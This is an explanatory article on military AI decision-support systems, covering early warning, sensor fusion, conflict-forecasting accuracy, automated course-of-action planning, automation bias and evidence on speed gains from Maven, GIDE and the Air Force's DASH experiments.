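# Military AI for early warning and real-time recommendations: how it works, how often it errs, and when people trust it too much

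## What do military warning and recommendation systems promise?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and advises a person, who can accept or reject the advice. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Some of it helps air-defence crews pick out objects in the sky, and some does simple calculations, such as working out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark, separates these older tools from AI-based ones by how they reach an answer. The older tools follow rules written by a programmer, so the same input always gives the same output. AI-based tools learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even specialists often struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

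The United States is adopting the newer kind quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force, and by October it had more than 300 AI projects in development, including both weapons and advisory tools. These details come from KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a news report on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

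Decision-support systems give commanders early warning, which is notice of a possible attack or other threat in time to respond. They also recommend courses of action, which are possible plans, such as which unit should respond to a threat and how. Both jobs usually depend on sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture of what is where. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) lists both among the Pentagon's goals for its future command networks. The software should track targets continuously, generate courses of action and "select optimal courses", which goes some way from advising towards deciding.

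### Where advice ends and an autonomous weapon begins

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The full definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) printed when the Pentagon last revised its directive, also covers weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input to fire. A decision-support system, by contrast, may find a target, rank it and propose a weapon, but a person then decides. An arrangement in which a person must approve an action before it happens is usually called a human in the loop.

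A setting can determine whether a drone is an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can run a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack; without that step, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon.

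Software that directs other machines is harder to classify. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that draft plans for commanders would fall under the present definitions. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, of the Washington think tank CSIS, argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that any software able to select and engage targets without a human should count as an autonomous weapon, whether or not it is inside a munition. At one point they also include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might cover much of the software now considered advisory. The question matters now because a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive.

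Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" because it is the usual term, but they point out that it assumes the software helps. A person can have the formal power to decide and still contribute very little to the decision.

### How far ahead a warning can reach

Warnings about missiles and aircraft come seconds to minutes ahead. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and a short-range one a few minutes, and passing the warning along can take up much of that time. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck headed both US Northern Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace. By his account, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, when a radar picked up a bomber, a chain of telephone calls went through the regional headquarters before reaching his own, which took minutes. "That's not good enough," he said, and he wanted everyone to see the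 same screen at once.

Troop and ship movements give hours to days of notice, because armies have to load vehicles and fleets have to leave port, and satellites can detect both. Forecasts of whether a conflict will break out are made weeks to months ahead and rely on more indirect evidence, because the people who will decide on war may not have made up their minds.

Longer notice is worth more. With three minutes a commander can shoot or take cover; with three days there is time to move forces or telephone the other side, and with three months there is time for diplomacy. But the forecast also changes in kind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about how people will act, for which good models and direct observations are lacking. Physics fixes most of a ballistic missile's path once its engine has burnt out. No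 equation of that sort covers a government's choice to invade, and wars are rare enough that a program has few examples to learn from. (Even at the short end physics only goes so far. It can tell a radar crew where an aircraft is heading, not whether the pilot is hostile.)

### "Days of advanced warning"

Advocates of these systems promise that software will examine more data than people can, detect threats earlier, offer commanders more options and let them decide before the opponent does. The Pentagon's AI office, on its page *CJADC2*, describes the aim as "informed decisions with greater speed and accuracy than our adversaries". CJADC2 (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control) is the US plan to link the sensors, data and command systems of all its services and those of its allies. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an Air Force account of a two-week experiment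 in Las Vegas, Henley (2026) likewise writes that US forces must decide faster than any adversary. In July 2026 Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, applied the same idea to alerts on computer networks. In the Lexington Institute's *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript* (2026), she argued that operators can no longer spend hours or days working out what an alert meant, and that the work has to move "from human speed to machine speed".

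The best-known version of the promise dates from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which VanHerck's commands began. The third experiment took place on 8–15 July 2021 with all 11 US combatant commands, which run American operations by region or function. According to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), the United States faced an opponent of similar strength in the scenario, and supply lines such as the Panama Canal were contested.

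VanHerck explained the method to reporters two weeks later, in a briefing that the blog Military Online reposted as *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). Software learns how many cars are normally in a particular car park near a place of interest. When the number differs from normal by more than a set amount, the software raises an alert, and staff point another sensor, such as a satellite, at the spot. He described the extra warning time as "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days".

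VanHerck said the data came from satellites and radars already in service, and he doubted that any of the technology was new; companies such as Amazon and Google had been pooling data this way for years. The days of warning came from examining the data sooner. An image that once might have waited for an analyst, or never reached one, now got attention within minutes. He described the radar chain across northern Canada and Alaska similarly. About 98% of its data had gone unanalysed until a program called Pathfinder began to process all of it.

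Press reports carried a second figure that is easy to confuse with the first. Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reported that the commander's decision cycle had shrunk from days to minutes in some instances. The decision cycle is the time a headquarters needs to take in information and choose, while days of warning are the time left before the event, so a force could greatly improve either one without improving the other.

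The car park example illustrates the claim of days of warning but does not prove it. A count of cars shows that something has changed, but a person still has to work out whether the cause is a mobilisation or a football match. Judging the claim would require knowing how often such alerts came before a real move and how often nothing followed. The Pentagon kept much of the experiment classified, so outsiders have to rely on VanHerck's word and his example.

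One reporter asked VanHerck whether a stream of alerts, read by people who already feared the opponent, might become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He replied that humans still made every decision and machines only provided options. He argued that late information forces leaders to react abruptly, while early information lets them pick up the phone or position forces to deter. He also told Breaking Defense that the tools were a way to avoid wars as well as win them. His argument seems right when the warning is true, but after a false warning, ships sent to deter an attack may look to the other side like preparation for one.

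The experiments had practical results. According to Nextgov's *DOD's emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says* (2024), the Pentagon's AI office took over the series and ran four rounds in 2023, and in February 2024 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced a first working version of CJADC2. The ninth round tested AI on how best to move supplies from one place to another. After the thirteenth, in spring 2025, officials left some of the data equipment in the Pacific for everyday operational use, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, its main software for intelligence and targeting, a permanent programme and in effect the core of CJADC2.

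It is harder to tell whether the promised days of warning materialized. The successes officials described to GAO in 2025 were in targeting and logistics. US Central Command, for example, credited methods from one GIDE event with a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. GAO also found that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress towards its goals. GAO recommended creating one, and its website listed that recommendation as still open.

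### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is an alarm for a real threat, a miss is a real threat that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm when there is no threat. VanHerck's command provided examples of both misses and false alarms in February 2023, with ordinary radar filters and no AI. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, he admitted that the military had missed earlier ones over the United States. Axios' *Top general says U.S. failed to detect previous Chinese balloons* (2023) reported that he called these misses a "domain awareness gap".

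His command then changed the filters. VanHerck told reporters that radars hide slow objects to keep clutter from filling the screen, in a briefing that Andrew Erickson posted as *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). After the command loosened the speed limits, the radars showed more objects, and within days fighters had shot down three more that nobody could identify. Officials judged that none of them posed a military threat but worried about civilian air traffic. Task & Purpose linked to a report that one may have been a hobby club's missing balloon. If so, the effort to miss fewer objects had produced a false alarm that led a fighter to fire a missile.

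Four related measures describe how a system performs over many cases. Suppose 10 hostile aircraft and 1,000 harmless ones cross a sector in a year, and the system raises an alarm for 9 of the hostile ones and 20 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of real threats for which the system raises an alarm | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless events for which the system raises an alarm | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
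| Base rate | How common real threats are among everything the system examines | 10 of 1,010, or about 1% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are true | 9 of 29, or about 31% |

### Trusting too much and too little

The value of a warning depends on how people respond to it. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, as when an air-defence officer fires on a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it a missile, although its speed and height do not match a missile's. A person may also fail to act because the software has raised no alarm, as when a watch officer sees landing craft gathering in a satellite photograph and does not report them.

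Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a convoy commander might overrule a route warning from software that has a better record than the unit's own scouts, and drive into an ambush.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies. For example, a crew might act immediately on a drone detector's alarms in open desert, where trials have shown it to be accurate, but check every alarm by eye in a city, where nobody has tested it. Conditions matter because, as CSET warns, AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data.

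A single outcome cannot show whether people are biased in how they rely on a machine. An officer who follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake by doing so, but may still have been right to rely on it. To show bias, researchers must compare how much people rely on a machine with how often that reliance is warranted, over many decisions.

Trusting a false alert and dismissing a true one can both kill people. Air-defence crews using the Patriot and Aegis systems have shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner, and a crew that dismisses a true missile alert loses minutes in which people could have reached shelter. Avoiding one error doesn't prevent the other. In the example above, a commander who distrusted the software and ignored all 29 alarms would avoid 20 needless scrambles but let through the 9 raids that the software had caught. An experiment can detect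 over-trust only if it gives its subjects some wrong advice, and under-trust only if it gives them some right advice.

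## How does a system turn sensor data into a warning and a recommendation?

A warning on a commander's screen is the result of a series of separate calculations, most of which use the previous one's output without checking it. In an invented example, a satellite photographs about 40 vehicles one morning in fields outside a small border town, where there are usually about a dozen. By noon, the headquarters responsible for that border has an alert, a ranked list of what the neighbouring army might do, and several proposed responses.

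Armies rarely publish how their systems turn sensor data into warnings and recommendations. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe a South Korean design that covers the whole chain from sensor to recommendation in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. Two of the three work for the country's defence ministry and its defence research agency. The design is a proposal, and they leave testing it to future work.

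### From photograph to map

The system first collects records, each with a time and a place, from satellites, radars, drones, radio intercepts and written reports. A vehicle that is under trees or arrives after the satellite has passed leaves no record, and later processing cannot supply one. Often the data exist but are stored in systems that do not connect to each other. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a think-tank report on American and British warning models, concludes that fixing the agencies' data problems would solve many technical difficulties that more AI research would not.

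Next, an image-recognition program draws a box around each patch of the photograph that resembles a vehicle, gives each box a score between 0 and 1, and keeps the boxes that score above a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the program keeps more of the vehicles under camouflage netting, but also more sheds and hay bales.

A classifier then labels what is in each box. It scores each vehicle type it was trained to recognise, and the scores add up to 1, for example 0.7 for a tank, 0.2 for a self-propelled gun and 0.1 for a lorry. If the next program receives only the top label, "tank", the uncertainty is lost. Because the scores must add up to 1, a machine that was absent from the training pictures, such as a new model of combine harvester, still gets the label of the known type it most resembles. Operators can in principle verify a vehicle label and retrain the software if it was wrong (Pfaff,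 2026, *From Reliability to Fit*).

Tracking links detections over time. The software predicts where a vehicle should be now from its last known position and speed, looks for a new detection nearby, and corrects its estimate, giving more weight to the prediction or the detection, whichever is less uncertain. The output is a track, which records one vehicle's position, speed and margin of error. A track can break when the vehicle goes out of sight, and the software may record the same vehicle as a new one when it reappears, so ten lorries shuttling between a depot and the field could look like 20 different lorries arriving.

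Sensor fusion updates the odds with each new report. Suppose one in five large vehicles in a district is a tank, so the odds that a given one is a tank are 1 to 4. The radar then returns a reading that tanks produce four times as often as other vehicles do. This multiplies the odds by four, making them even, or 50%. An equally strong report from a border post multiplies them by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. But the second multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. If the border post was repeating what the radar crew had told it, the probability is still 50%.

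Park and colleagues would use a different kind of model for each kind of data: computer vision for images and video, language processing for speech and text, and recurrent neural networks, which read values in sequence, for continuous sensor readings. Fusion merges the results into a map of the enemy's forces. The software also estimates where unseen units should be, based on what it has learned of the enemy's doctrine (its standard way of fighting). It places artillery behind hills, for example, and command posts on high ground along the main line of attack. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

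Human intelligence officers make the same kind of guess, and it is a good one if the enemy follows its own manual. But in the border case, the system could see 25 apparent tanks in a field and draw a dashed artillery battalion behind the next ridge, even though no sensor has detected a gun. The later steps then use the whole map, including the dashed lines.

### Unusual is not the same as hostile

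To raise an alert, the software must compare what it has detected with what is usually there. Say it has counted vehicles in these fields every day for a year and found an average of 12, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation) of 4. A count of 40 is 28 above the average, or seven standard deviations, so its anomaly score is seven. VanHerck's car-park alerts worked on the same principle.

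A different method recognises known threats. The software learns from labelled examples of past preparations for an attack, such as fuel lorries and bridging equipment arriving together, and outputs how closely the present scene resembles them. Because it depends on those examples, it can miss an attack prepared in a new way. An anomaly detector needs only a record of ordinary days, so it can catch something new, but it also raises false alarms over harvests, military exercises and flood-relief convoys. It can also miss a gradual build-up. If a neighbouring country adds one vehicle every few days and the software keeps updating its average, no single day will stand out.

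A score of seven standard deviations means the count is very unusual, but its cause is still as uncertain as it was with the car park. To narrow it down, someone has to compare how often an army would put 40 vehicles here if it were about to invade, if it were on exercise, or if it wanted to frighten its neighbour into a concession. If the answer is about the same in all three cases, the count doesn't help to tell them apart, however high the score. A field hospital stocking up on blood would be better evidence of an invasion, because an exercise seldom requires extra blood.

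Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which do not. By this distinction, classifying the vehicles is a puzzle and the enemy's intent is a mystery. That may be slightly too strong, because whether the army crosses the border by Friday will be known on Saturday. Over many such forecasts, one could score a system much as meteorologists score rain forecasts, but invasions are rare, so there are few cases to score.

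### How well models forecast conflict

There are more cases of armed conflict in general, and researchers have scored forecasts of it for years. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed a leading system, VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System). Every month it uses data on past violence, economies, climate, geography and political institutions to forecast deaths in conflicts that involve a state, up to three years ahead. According to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), the head of VIEWS has trained NATO officials on the approach, and the German armed forces' university in Munich is building a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry that will also analyse images.

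VIEWS has a decent record of predicting which countries will be deadliest. PRIO (2025) reports that it correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries for 2024 and six of the ten for 2023. Big wars seldom end within a year, though, so repeating the previous year's list would probably get several right too.

Its death tolls tend to err on the low side, as PRIO acknowledges. For 2026 the model projected 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, less than half of the 59,600 recorded in 2025 by the time of the forecast, partly because it allowed for the chance that the war would end. Iran was not among the ten countries with the highest projected tolls, yet by May 2026 it had fought the United States and reached an uneasy truce. (That alone does not make the forecast a miss, since the list ranks deaths and says nothing about new wars as such.)

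Country totals are too coarse for watching a border, so finer forecasts divide the map into cells about 55 kilometres across at the equator. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) presents a model that uses only past patterns of violence and tests it over 36 months. Its AUC was 0.93, which means it gave a randomly chosen violent case a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful one 93% of the time. Its average precision (roughly, the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over different alarm thresholds) was only 0.27. The two numbers differ so much because violence is rare. The best version of VIEWS, with hundreds more variables, did only slightly better.

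*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports more recent scores at this scale, comparing a new model with VIEWS on the year from August 2024 to July 2025. VIEWS had an average R² of 0.169 and the new model 0.576, where 1 means that the forecasts match the real death counts perfectly. The comparison puts VIEWS at a disadvantage because the counts included attacks on civilians and fighting between non-state groups, which VIEWS was not designed to forecast. One limit of the new model is that it trains separately on each cell, so it has only zeros to learn from in a cell where nobody has died.

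In 2023 PRIO launched a contest in which teams forecast conflict deaths for July 2024 to June 2025 before they happened, and 13 research institutions contributed. As of February 2025, the leader for both countries and cells was the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, a much simpler method that forecasts from conflict history. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the entries. Its models had beaten benchmarks of that type almost every time on data from 2018 to 2023. In the contest they trailed Conflictology, though they were among its closest challengers for cells.

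Past violence is hard to improve on as a predictor of war. Mittermaier and colleagues explain that poverty and weak institutions raise the risk of war but barely change from month to month, so they can't be used to predict when a war will start. Recent deaths are often the only data that are both local and up to date. Places in very similar circumstances also end up with very different outcomes. Current systems are therefore much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when fighting will start.

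The way models learn makes this worse. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) found deaths in only 0.2% of observations, each covering one cell for one month. A model trained to keep its average error small will do well by forecasting almost nothing for quiet cells. Suppose such a cell has a 1-in-200 chance of a battle that kills 400 people. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is two deaths, which nobody would read as a warning. Around existing wars, the same training leads models to spread the forecast deaths over too many cells. On the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells, largely in and around those where people had died the year before, but only seven cells had that many deaths. Schincariol's own model, which matches the current pattern of deaths with similar patterns from the past, forecast eight such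 cells.

Some results on new wars look better. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model based on news topics that predicted almost 90% of outbreaks a year ahead, but also flagged 20% of the cases in which no war followed. The model counted a conflict as a civil war only once it had caused 1,000 battle deaths, and one of its inputs was whether a conflict with at least 25 deaths was already under way, so some of its predictions were that small wars would grow. A member of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk team, which uses VIEWS, told The Economist that even the better models help only once strife has begun, and that all of them seem unreliable on new conflicts.

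A model of this kind could give a fair estimate of whether shelling will continue if the border in the example has seen it for months. But if the border has been quiet for 30 years, the model will probably put the risk near zero, and the 40 vehicles won't change that, because it doesn't take satellite vehicle counts as input. Better data might help somewhat, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts without ending strategic surprise, partly because the data needed to prevent it are often missing or corrupted.

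### From the enemy's plans to a recommended response

The headquarters has to plan even if the forecast is poor. In the design by Park and colleagues, software drafts several courses of action for the enemy and estimates how likely and how threatening each one is. For the border, it might give a show of force 70%, a raid on the town 25% and a full advance 5%. Ranked by likelihood, the show of force comes first and the advance last. If the three would do damage of 1, 20 and 500 on a common scale, multiplying each probability by its damage gives 0.7, 5 and 25, which reverses the order. The ranking therefore depends on whether threats are ordered by likelihood or by expected damage, and that choice can't be made from sensor data.

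The software then generates courses of action for its own side. Older designs list the moves open to each unit, discard those that terrain or fuel rule out, run the remaining combinations through a simulation and keep the ones that score best. If each unit has a choice of four routes and three starting times, it has 12 options, so five units have 248,832 possible plans and ten have about 62 billion. Because the number of combinations grows so fast, designers simplify the simulation. For large formations, it may reduce the terrain to a grid of hexagons and a whole unit to a single number for its combat power. A plan could then score best only because the grid leaves out a marsh.

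A language model instead takes in the mission, the available forces and a description of the terrain as text, and writes a plan by repeatedly predicting the next words. Nobody has to define the possible moves in advance, and an officer can ask for changes in ordinary language. Park and colleagues cite COA-GPT, a 2024 system by Goecks and Waytowich, as a sign that language models can produce courses of action quickly. A well-written plan may still send tanks over a bridge that can't carry them, so it needs a check by simulation or by staff.

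In their own architecture, Park and colleagues use a language model for a narrower job at the start, extracting the stated and implied tasks from the higher headquarters' order. They want more precision here than anywhere else in planning, because a mistake about the mission spoils every plan that follows. In their worked example, a battalion must secure a hill and a road against roughly three enemy companies. They write that current AI could generate every possible plan if given data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. That may be true for a simplified battalion, but the arithmetic above makes it hard to believe for anything much larger.

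A war game then plays each friendly plan against the enemy's most likely one and scores it on its chance of success, expected losses and reliability. Testing against only one enemy plan risks choosing the worse friendly plan. Suppose the enemy has two options, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Plan A succeeds 80% of the time against the likelier option and 20% against the other, while Plan B succeeds 70% and 60% of the time. Plan A wins the war game, but across both options it succeeds 56% of the time and Plan B 66%. The paper warns that poor intelligence leads to wrong predictions of the enemy's plan, and that manoeuvres based on those predictions may fail.

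The success rates also depend on the source of the war game's assumptions about what works. Today's military simulations mostly follow fixed rules, which Park and colleagues consider too simple for a modern battlefield. They propose training a replacement on historical combat data, doctrine and the plans that officers judged best in tactical discussions. To the extent that the replacement learns from those discussions, "80% success" partly means that experienced officers would like the plan, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the plan would win.

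Finally the commander sees the result, perhaps a map and three plans, with the recommended one at the top. If each of eight steps were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right only about two-thirds of the time. A success rate shown beside the top plan may not reflect those errors, because the war game usually runs as if the map were correct. Park and colleagues want the display to explain how the system reached each result and in which phase of the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage. That would help an officer question the war game, but the officer would also need to see the photograph and the 0.7 to question the 25 tanks.

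### Who decides what an outcome is worth

All of these steps produce estimates. In their influential paper *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and argue that AI provides only the estimates, which they call prediction. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, which includes naming a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting a war. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this principle to machine learning, which makes prediction easier, and conclude that AI will make human judgment in war more important.

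How far a machine can take over, on this view, depends on the data and on how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

The border case starts in the lower left, with plenty of images and a hard choice, but the opponent can move it to the lower right by making the images less reliable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change any problem that AI has become good at solving. For example, a neighbour who knew that software was counting vehicles could fill one field with decoys and bring the soldiers to another in buses.

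Software that ranks options still depends on a person to judge how bad each outcome would be. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%. Planners score the harm from an attack at 100 points if the nearest brigade is still in barracks and 20 if it has already moved to the border. Moving it adds 5 points for fuel, tired crews and alarm on the other side. The expected harm is 10 points for waiting and 7 for moving, so the software recommends moving. If the commander thinks the alarm matters more and raises the 5 points to 15, the expected harm of moving rises to 17 and the software recommends waiting, even though its predictions are the same.

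*Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) proposes making such values explicit. The three US Air Force officers who wrote it would have commanders set the values and leave machines to do most of the listing of options, possible results and probabilities. In one example, destroying an enemy aircraft carrier adds 1,000 points and each fighter jet lost subtracts 500. A commander who holds those values should be indifferent between sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two while losing two jets. If she strongly prefers one outcome, the points are wrong and she should change them. Once the values are in the software, it can act on them at machine speed.

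This is compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, since they accept that people can automate a decision when they can specify the judgment in advance. But it weakens their conclusion that people will matter more, because one officer or contractor may set the points once for thousands of later recommendations, and the commander who receives them may never learn how many points a jet was worth. The design by Park and colleagues requires a similar choice. To rank plans on success, losses and reliability, someone must decide how many casualties an extra five percentage points of success would justify.

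Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) stress in *Prediction and Judgment* that war may not offer the good data and clear judgment that AI depends on. Values fixed in advance can go out of date. If peace talks open on the morning the vehicles appear, sending a brigade to the border should carry a penalty of far more than 5 points, but the software will keep using 5 until someone changes it.

The problem is harder to fix with language models, which already help with ranking in real operations. Park and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, helps prioritise potential targets within the Maven Smart System. Someone can instruct such a model to avoid provoking the neighbour, but the model may not contain an explicit numerical penalty for moving a brigade. If it recommends the move, the balance it strikes between alarm and readiness comes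 from its training, and perhaps nobody at the headquarters chose that balance.

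## How much faster do forces act with these systems, and what happens to human review?

Claims about the speed of these systems often conflate faster processing, earlier warning and better outcomes. A force can gain one without the others, as with the two figures from the GIDE experiments. A headquarters that examines a satellite photograph in a minute instead of an hour may find no additional threats, or may bomb the wrong building sooner. Armed forces have published many figures on processing but very few on warning or outcomes.

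### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET policy brief (Probasco, 2024), about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised looking for possible targets, identifying and locating them, removing the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning each to a firing unit. The most advanced exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets.

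Much of the saving probably came from moving information faster. Without Maven, Probasco writes, the army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to satellite images, and they handle requests and approvals manually. The software highlights images for analysts to check, then passes the request up the chain of command and on to a firing unit. In a 2026 interview quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On his figures, if software took over all the collecting, the same staff would have about 33 times as much time for analysis.

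Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023, but did not run their own trial. The comparison is also between an exercise and a real war, and between the satellites and networks of the 2020s and those of 2003. It is decent evidence that a small team can now process as much as a very large one once did. It doesn't address earlier warning, and results from practice targets can't show whether a faster cell hits the right things in war.

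In Probasco's comparison of the two cells, one matched the other's performance with a hundredth of the staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's brief but describes the saving as one of time, crediting the corps with cutting the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

### From exercises to war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed, but doesn't explain how it got the earlier number. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a statement quoted by CSET that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first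 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

These high strike counts also required many aircraft and missiles, so it is hard to say how much Maven contributed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that no outsiders knew exactly how, or how extensively, US forces were using Maven.

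The counts also don't show how many of the 13,000 sites were correctly identified on the target list. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites figures reported in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. CSIS says the software has improved a lot since then, and argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour because analysts can check the AI's labels on the same screen. That makes checking easier but doesn't guarantee that people will do it when they have 1,000 targets to get through.

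The war also showed that a force that uses targeting software to attack very quickly can still fail to detect an attack on itself. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Army investigators found that US and allied forces had intercepted most of the incoming weapons but never detected this one, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Soldiers at the post said they had seen pre-war intelligence that the post was on an Iranian target list. The reported findings don't mention AI, and one miss in a very heavy barrage is a poor measure of any warning system.

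Delta, the best known of Ukraine's several systems, gathers battlefield sensor data in one place and, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, gives algorithmic recommendations. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and helped map targets. That figure, which Chatham House repeats, covers Ukraine's AI in general, not only Delta. It is evidence of faster processing, since no army could spare enough people to watch that much video, but it measures how much video the software takes in, not what it produces. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds partly autonomous drones for the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

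### Crews and software in Las Vegas

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, most of them from private companies, get about two weeks to build a planning tool, and the Air Force then compares its output with what crews manage by themselves. After DASH 1, in April 2025, the Air Force announced shorter decision times and better decisions, as AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reported. It later put the gain in speed at sevenfold, with no more mistakes than people made. The next two rounds produced more detailed numbers:

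| | DASH 2 (2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best weapon for a target | Draft whole plans, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base |
| People without AI | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Workable options | About the same share as people; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

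The DASH 2 figures come from Henley's Air Force account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and from Major General Robert Claude's remarks to reporters in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

Estimates of how much faster the machines were in DASH 2 depend on the calculation. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said they were 16 times faster, and *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) repeats his figure. Comparing sixteen minutes with the machines' eight seconds gives 120 times. Breaking Defense compared the time per option and got 400 times.

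Two of the tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each option would need 50 hours to review one tool's output. The software ranked its options so the crew could start at the top, but much of the choice then depends on the ranking.

Claude said that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, and a tired crew could easily miss one. This is consistent with Henley's report that the software was about as accurate as people, because people make mistakes too. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and expected the error rate to fall. Henley reports that one change to one algorithm would have raised the algorithm's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

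The DASH 3 comparison, 97% against 48%, is biased towards the machines because it sets the best of seven tools against the crews as a group. Henley gives no share for the other six. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the Air Force had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new documents and one hour. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet so that its software could read them. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out.

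The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Bad weather caused the example error that Claude gave from DASH 2, so the 97% might not hold in a storm.

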